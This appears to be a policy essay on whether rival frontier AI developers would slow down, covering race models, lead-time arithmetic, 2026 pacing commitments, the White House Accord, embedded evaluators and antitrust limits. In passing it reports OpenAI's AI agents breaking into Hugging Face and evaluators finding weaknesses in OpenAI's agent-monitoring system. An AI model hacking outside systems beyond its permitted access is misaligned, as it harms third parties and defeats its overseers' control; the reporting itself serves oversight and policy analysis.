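### Would rivals slow down without a rule?

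*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they hold back until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

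The risk of disaster may have to be quite high before firms would gain from an agreement to slow down. Suppose two firms' profits each grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. If both slow to the pace of safety research, they each give up 10 percentage points of growth a year. Slowing down is then better for both only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 10% a year. But this counts only the firms' own lost profits, and developers that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at a lower risk.

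Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities is dangerous, but in their model teams can't respond to one another. When firms can respond, information helps them catch cheating early. This is one argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company.

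*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three developers racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that set the pace best for the three developers jointly would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

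The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, not findings. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. With an assumed risk of 25%, the common rule cuts the risk to about 4%. The model is more useful for comparing restraint by one developer with restraint by all of them.

If only one of the three developers adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing capacity they spend on making AI models more capable from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this reduction comes from the developer's own slowdown. That developer contributes a third of the danger in the model, so the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals didn't react.

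If each developer's models add a risk of their own, every developer that slows down reduces the total risk, even if no others do. But if the danger comes only from the world's most capable model, one developer slowing down does not reduce it while an equally advanced rival keeps going.

### How much time can a group of developers buy?

Suppose the members of an agreement are equally advanced and *L* months ahead of the best outsider, so the outsider will reach today's frontier in *L* months. The members slow to a fraction *r* of full speed while the outsider continues at full speed.

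After *t* months, the members have made *rt* months' worth of progress and the outsider has made *t* months' worth, so the outsider has closed (1 − *r*)*t* months of the gap. It catches up when this equals *L*, after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

If an outsider starts 6 months behind and the members go at half speed, the outsider catches up after 12 months. By then the members have made only 6 months of progress, so the frontier is 6 months behind where it would have been. After that the outsider leads at full speed, so the delay stops growing.

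| Members' speed | Outsider catches up after | Total delay | Delay after the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 90% of full speed | 60 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |

The total delay is always *L*, because the outsider reaches each level of capability *L* months after the leaders would have without a slowdown, no matter how much the leaders slow down. A milder slowdown spreads the same delay over more time. That is a drawback if dangerous capabilities are only a year away, because most of the delay would come too late.

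The delay also shrinks the members' lead over the outsider. If they insist on staying two months ahead, they can delay by only four months.

Imagine six developers. A leads, and B, C, D, E and F are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12 months behind it.

| Members | Best outsider | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 3 months |
| A, B, C and D | E | 9 months |
| Everyone except B | B | 1 month |
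| Everyone except A | A | None |

An agreement between two developers can therefore achieve more than one among five. A nine-month delay requires A, B, C and D to join, and if any of them refuses, adding E and F doesn't make up for it.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in November 2026 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, so developers of open-weight models are probably at least as far behind.

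On these figures, a single US developer that slowed down could delay the frontier by a few months at most, and not at all if a rival was equally advanced. An agreement among all the leading US developers could delay it by 6 to 12 months. A longer delay would require the leading Chinese developers to join too.

A deal between just two companies might delay frontier AI somewhat. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, those two could delay it by as many months as they are ahead of the third-best developer, though Amodei's figures suggest that this isn't many.

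All these gaps are uncertain. Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see the race, and "rarely more than" describes an upper limit, not an average. A developer with a strong unreleased model may also be further ahead than its public models suggest.

The gaps are still short compared with the delays that advocates of slowing down hope for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. American companies alone could provide a year at most. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and no domestic agreement could delay it nearly that long.

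In Gan's scenario, the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, so a year's delay would be valuable but would leave most of the risk.

The members could also try to lengthen their lead, because each extra month of lead lets them slow down by another month. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei thinks a key part of pacing is keeping democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible.

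### Do outsiders keep to their own pace?

The formula assumes the outsider's speed doesn't depend on what the members do. If the outsider instead moves at speed *q*, it catches up after *L*/(*q* − *r*) months, and the delay by then is (1 − *r*)*L*/(*q* − *r*) months. The table again uses a 6-month lead and members at half speed.

| Outsider's speed | Catches up after | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|
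| 125% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 50% or less | Never | Grows while the agreement lasts |

Outsiders might slow down because they learn from the leaders. One way they learn is by distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. If a Chinese developer made much of its progress this way, it would slow down when the American models stopped improving. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Chinese companies are falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. The commenter offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier very far after catching up. If that is right, the delay would also be longer than *L*.

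Outsiders also face limits that don't depend on the leaders' pace, such as a shortage of chips. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have much more of it.

Outsiders could also speed up if the members' customers, investors and engineers moved to them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Members of an agreement might feel the same pressure once an outsider had overtaken them. But participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so restraint by one developer might encourage some restraint in others. The experiment was a simple game, and companies with boards and investors could behave differently.

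Gan's model suggests that close rivals would respond only slightly to one developer slowing down. If two developers cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing capacity because the third has slowed down, they would finish after about 20 months instead of 18, according to the model's formula.

It seems reasonable to treat the speed of developers outside the agreement as fixed if the agreement lasts a few months, but not if it lasts several years. Over that time, the leaders' published research, products and hiring would all affect how fast the others move.

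### What did developers do in 2026?

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

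According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Its position became more urgent after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

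Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow AI development by itself. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do.

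Altman soon expressed support for pacing, as did Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. With Amodei, they lead four of the five largest US developers. But their support didn't commit them to any particular speed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto.

OpenAI unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

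*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, set out principles for a federal law that would include pacing and a limit on AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities and model serving to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build better ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

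The AI Futures Project modeled what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Running the whole frontier at about 94% of full speed for six weeks would cause the same delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

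The waiting period could matter more. The group estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied the whole time AI was taking over AI research, would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain.

Two or three days doesn't fully measure the training delay, because Amodei said its purpose was to improve security and alignment before training began. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have needed its computers for other work anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's plans, so the transfer of staff is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up.

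### Can a promise depend on what rivals do?

Some company policies make safety promises conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, conclude that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

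Such clauses are understandable, because a careful company's restraint protects fewer people if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But the clauses also let the least careful capable developer influence everyone's standards. If one company released a model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own most of the way to that level and still comply with its framework. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own.

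Under a minimum participation clause, each of five developers could promise to slow to half speed once the other four had made the same promise. To avoid losing their lead, they would return to full speed if a developer outside the agreement came within two months of the frontier.

The November proposals don't go that far. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, was published the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal doesn't specify who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

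Developers would also need a common measure of progress. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own figures on internal code, so nobody else can verify them. A developer could cheat by improving its models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

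Antitrust law may prohibit even a well-designed agreement between competitors to pause (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

### Self-interest, China and the case for doing more

Many critics don't trust the people who propose pacing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter rules would probably entrench the company.

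This criticism has some merit, because a common slowdown protects the leader for longer. If A is one month ahead of B and both go at half speed, B needs two months to reach A's current position. Later entrants might also find it harder to challenge the companies that wrote the rules. On the other hand, Anthropic has accepted some disadvantages before any rival agreed to do the same, which a company that only wanted to freeze the ranking would have little reason to do. Those disadvantages are small so far, so they are only weak evidence about its motives. Amodei's motives don't affect whether a slowdown would work, though they are a good reason not to let Anthropic design it. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

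The objection about China is that American restraint would give the lead to an authoritarian government. Amodei partly shares this worry and considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. The objection is weakest at the start of a slowdown. If US developers are 6 to 12 months ahead, a three-month delay still leaves them 3 to 9 months ahead. The objection gets stronger with each month of delay, and an agreement that ignored it would eventually put a Chinese developer in the lead. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, so the objection shouldn't decide whether to slow down.

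Chinese state media were also hostile. According to Alberto, the *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. This response was likely, since the plan called for China to cooperate while denying it chips.

Others think pacing is far too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. It would have US developers resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

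Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it would take to learn to build these systems safely. If one more year would be enough, the leading US developers might be able to gain it by slowing down on their own. If it takes many years, adding more American companies won't help, and the agreement would need Chinese signatories.

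## Do developers keep voluntary commitments?

Developers have mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice and that outsiders could check, such as publishing a safety framework. They have a weaker record of keeping promises about security, outside access and stopping work on dangerous models. An agreement to slow down would require a large sacrifice and be hard to check, so this record gives little reason to expect that developers would keep one without outside pressure.

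### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous behavior, guard unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do.

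Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

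The results for individual promises varied much more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 of 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test models for all the listed risks | 2 of 16 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

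Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the lowest average of the eight commitments, and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so some companies may protect their weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The average was also low, at 34%, for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy doesn't explain that score, because outsiders have to know about a reward to respond to it.

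The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do, so they would probably have done so without a commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical advice on safety frameworks, which may have helped its members score higher. But they are also rich companies with large safety teams, which could explain their scores too, and a single round of scores isn't enough to tell whether joining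 made a difference.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last added to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

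Many signers missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, and some never published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, names 11 signers with published frameworks. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had published one. The other eight included all three Chinese signers, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The five largest US developers had all published frameworks, although METR listed xAI's as a draft.

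A 60% publication rate is therefore better than it looks for American frontier AI, because it matters little if a company that doesn't train frontier models fails to publish. But the rate is worse than it looks for an international agreement, because no Chinese signer publishes, and Chinese developers are the most likely to catch up if American companies slow down.

The published frameworks also scored poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the current median. Many commitments were so vague that the researchers thought outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

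In the most demanding Seoul promise, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework before it reaches one. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026 with a version that dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* advises reading it as a plan and not as a set of commitments.

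Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly things Anthropic had done, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that these cost the company a lot. Anthropic's written commitments are therefore a poor guide to its behavior, since it has made sacrifices it never promised and has also withdrawn promises that might have required it to make others.

### The White House Accord

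President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei signed for Anthropic, while Brockman signed for OpenAI instead of Altman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they accepted:

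1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The Accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

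The Accord is voluntary in the sense that no law required anyone to sign and no official can punish a company for breaking it. But companies may find it hard to turn down a president. The federal government buys AI and controls exports, and in June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS. Nothing suggests that Trump threatened the signers, though each of them had reasons to stay on good terms with him. This gave them a reason to sign, but not much reason to comply strictly, since Trump himself wants light regulation. (A signer that lied to customers about its audits could still face a claim under ordinary consumer law.)

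The five largest US developers all signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon didn't, although both had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments. No foreign developer signed, including Mistral and DeepSeek. The Accord may therefore have enough signers to improve safety practices among US frontier developers, but it has the same gap in its coverage of Chinese developers as the Seoul commitments.

On December 3, officials met the six companies and set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

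| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim" to have the board committee review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. In January anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But without common standards, it will be much harder to tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

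### What access did evaluators get?

In September Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic's evaluators were supposed to have access similar to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

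Talking to staff may be the most valuable part. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who could question any employee might have heard about those warnings, which test results alone would not have revealed.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, it announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require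 narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

The agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on November 16 have much narrower terms. The table combines details from NDTV's report, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
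|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against their developers | Four months, and OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
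| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether the company follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat. The researchers may have a grievance, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still widen access later.

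ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to its promises under the Accord. The assessments may well be enough to comply. If so, a company can satisfy the Accord with an assessment much weaker than the one its chief executive promised two weeks before signing.

Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts donations and doesn't take payment from developers, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though developers give it free use of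 their models. It also depends on developers for access, which they could end.

### What have evaluators reported?

The new arrangements are only weeks old, so most published findings come from earlier pilots and separate reviews. These findings suggest that outsiders can find real problems and are willing to publish them.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). SpaceXAI didn't take part. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about overall risk.

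Evaluators had less freedom at OpenAI. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards.

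The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was even shorter. The researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the most relevant to an agreement on pace. After 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details could show rivals how to go faster.

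That concern is reasonable, but it makes any promise to slow down harder to verify, because the evidence that a company was keeping its promise might also help its competitors. The measurement is also imprecise. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With that much uncertainty, an evaluator could probably detect a full stop, but not whether a company was keeping a promise to go at three-quarter speed.

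Safety is even harder to measure than speed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are difficult to apply outside the test settings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or disprove. Even with better access, evaluators could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without knowing whether the procedures made its models safe.

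### Why did Responsible Care disappoint?

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry feared stricter laws. Its trade association introduced a program called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes on matters like pollution and accident prevention, but the association didn't send inspectors or expel companies that fell short.

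Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in a study published in 2000. Federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions, so they could compare thousands of plants inside and outside the program over about ten years. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better image.

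King and Lenox compared how fast companies improved, whereas Wang and colleagues compared companies' scores at one moment. The high scores of Frontier Model Forum members therefore don't show that the forum made a difference, because its members could score well every year without its help.

Responsible Care also shows that public disclosure isn't enough. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's reported emissions, but nothing in the program penalized companies for a bad record. Publishing AI audits may have just as little effect if nobody acts on the findings.

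### Why did the nuclear operators do better?

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Most people who have studied INPO consider it a success. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the following decade, although federal regulation also became stricter, so INPO wasn't the only cause.

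INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends a week or more at each plant and then grades it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, who don't want their peers to see them with the lowest grades. Secrecy helps operators speak openly about their mistakes, but it also means the public has to trust the result.

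The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry insurance, so a company that left INPO would risk losing its ability to run its plant. Operators also share the cost of a major accident at any operator's plant, which gives each a financial reason to care how the others behave.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this peer pressure, since it keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can close them. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure worked much better after the shutdown. It pressed the owner's board to change its management, and the top executives left.

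In the 1980s most nuclear operators had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. But AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one could learn valuable secrets at another. They would need inspectors who don't work for a rival, which is one reason to prefer nonprofits like METR.

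### Which conditions does the Accord meet?

These cases point to four conditions that help a voluntary promise hold.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, more than 100 | Several dozen | Yes, six |
| Others can see what members do | Emissions only | Yes, through inspections | Partly |
| Leaving or cheating is costly | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
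| A law or regulator in reserve | Yes, but with little connection to the program | Yes | Only in some states |

Having few members is probably the least important of the four. It makes cheating easier to notice and makes it harder for any one company to hide behind the others. But INPO worked with dozens of members because it had a large staff to inspect them, and even six companies can ignore a promise if nobody checks.

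The Accord's signers could improve visibility without any new law. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could give every evaluator the same minimum access and publication rights. Each company now negotiates its own terms, which makes it hard to tell a cautious company from a secretive one. INPO's experience suggests that some details could stay confidential, as long as someone with power over the company saw them.

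The Accord's biggest weakness is how little a company would lose by leaving. OpenAI offered its evaluators much less than Altman had promised, and so far the main consequence seems to have been criticism. Insurers or large business customers could give companies more reason to stay by insisting on a good audit, as the nuclear insurer does. A company about to sell shares might also worry that a broken promise would scare investors.

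Backing a voluntary promise with law would help most when the promise is expensive to keep. When the Seoul commitments appeared, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that formal regulation would eventually have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly. California law now does this for safety frameworks, and Illinois law will do it for audits in 2028. If the Accord's audits turn out to be weak, large developers will still have to undergo the audits Illinois requires.

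No state law requires a developer to slow down or to withhold a dangerous model. The Accord allows for later legislation, and a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But a president who praises self-policing is unlikely to pressure companies into keeping an expensive promise. For now, state legislatures and attorneys general pose the more credible threat.

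## May competing developers legally agree on limits?

US antitrust law probably lets developers share incident reports and write common safety tests, but it may well prohibit them from agreeing to limit training or delay releases. An agreement to slow down works only if every developer near the frontier joins, but that would leave customers with no alternative supplier, which is the kind of harm antitrust law is meant to prevent.

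### What does the Sherman Act prohibit?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this to ban only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate companies, so a developer that decides by itself to slow down doesn't violate it.

Courts judge agreements in two ways. Some are illegal per se, meaning the court doesn't consider their effects or the reasons for them. The standard example is price fixing, but the rule also covers agreements between rivals simply to produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If it does, the companies can point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, but the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive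 agreement would have achieved them.

Even two small developers could violate the per se rule, because it applies regardless of the group's size. Size matters a great deal under the rule of reason. If only SpaceXAI and Mistral agreed to postpone their next models, customers could switch to Claude or ChatGPT, but they would have to wait if all the leading developers agreed to postpone theirs.

aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has recommended a 25% market-share threshold for joint research. If the five largest US developers made up the whole market, and computing capacity measured their shares, even the two smallest would together exceed that threshold, with 26%.

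A larger group can also do more damage, and each member is liable for all of it. Suppose an agreement among four developers cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. A court would triple the $480 million in damage to $1.44 billion, and the subscribers could collect the full amount from any one of the four.

A pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might treat it as illegal per se. In a partial precedent, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled by promising to stop. AI developers would have a much better motive, since they would be delaying a danger instead of a safeguard, but motive counts for little under the per se rule.

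### Why is safety a weak defense?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethics rule that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition generally produces better results, and that an industry couldn't exempt itself because it disagreed with Congress.

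In 1990, the Court was just as strict with lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, and had agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. It held their boycott illegal per se, even though higher fees might have improved their clients' defense.

AI developers have a better argument than the engineers did. A client who wants a safe bridge can pay for one, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe might never have bought anything from the company that caused it. Felstead suggests courts might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. But one of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition.

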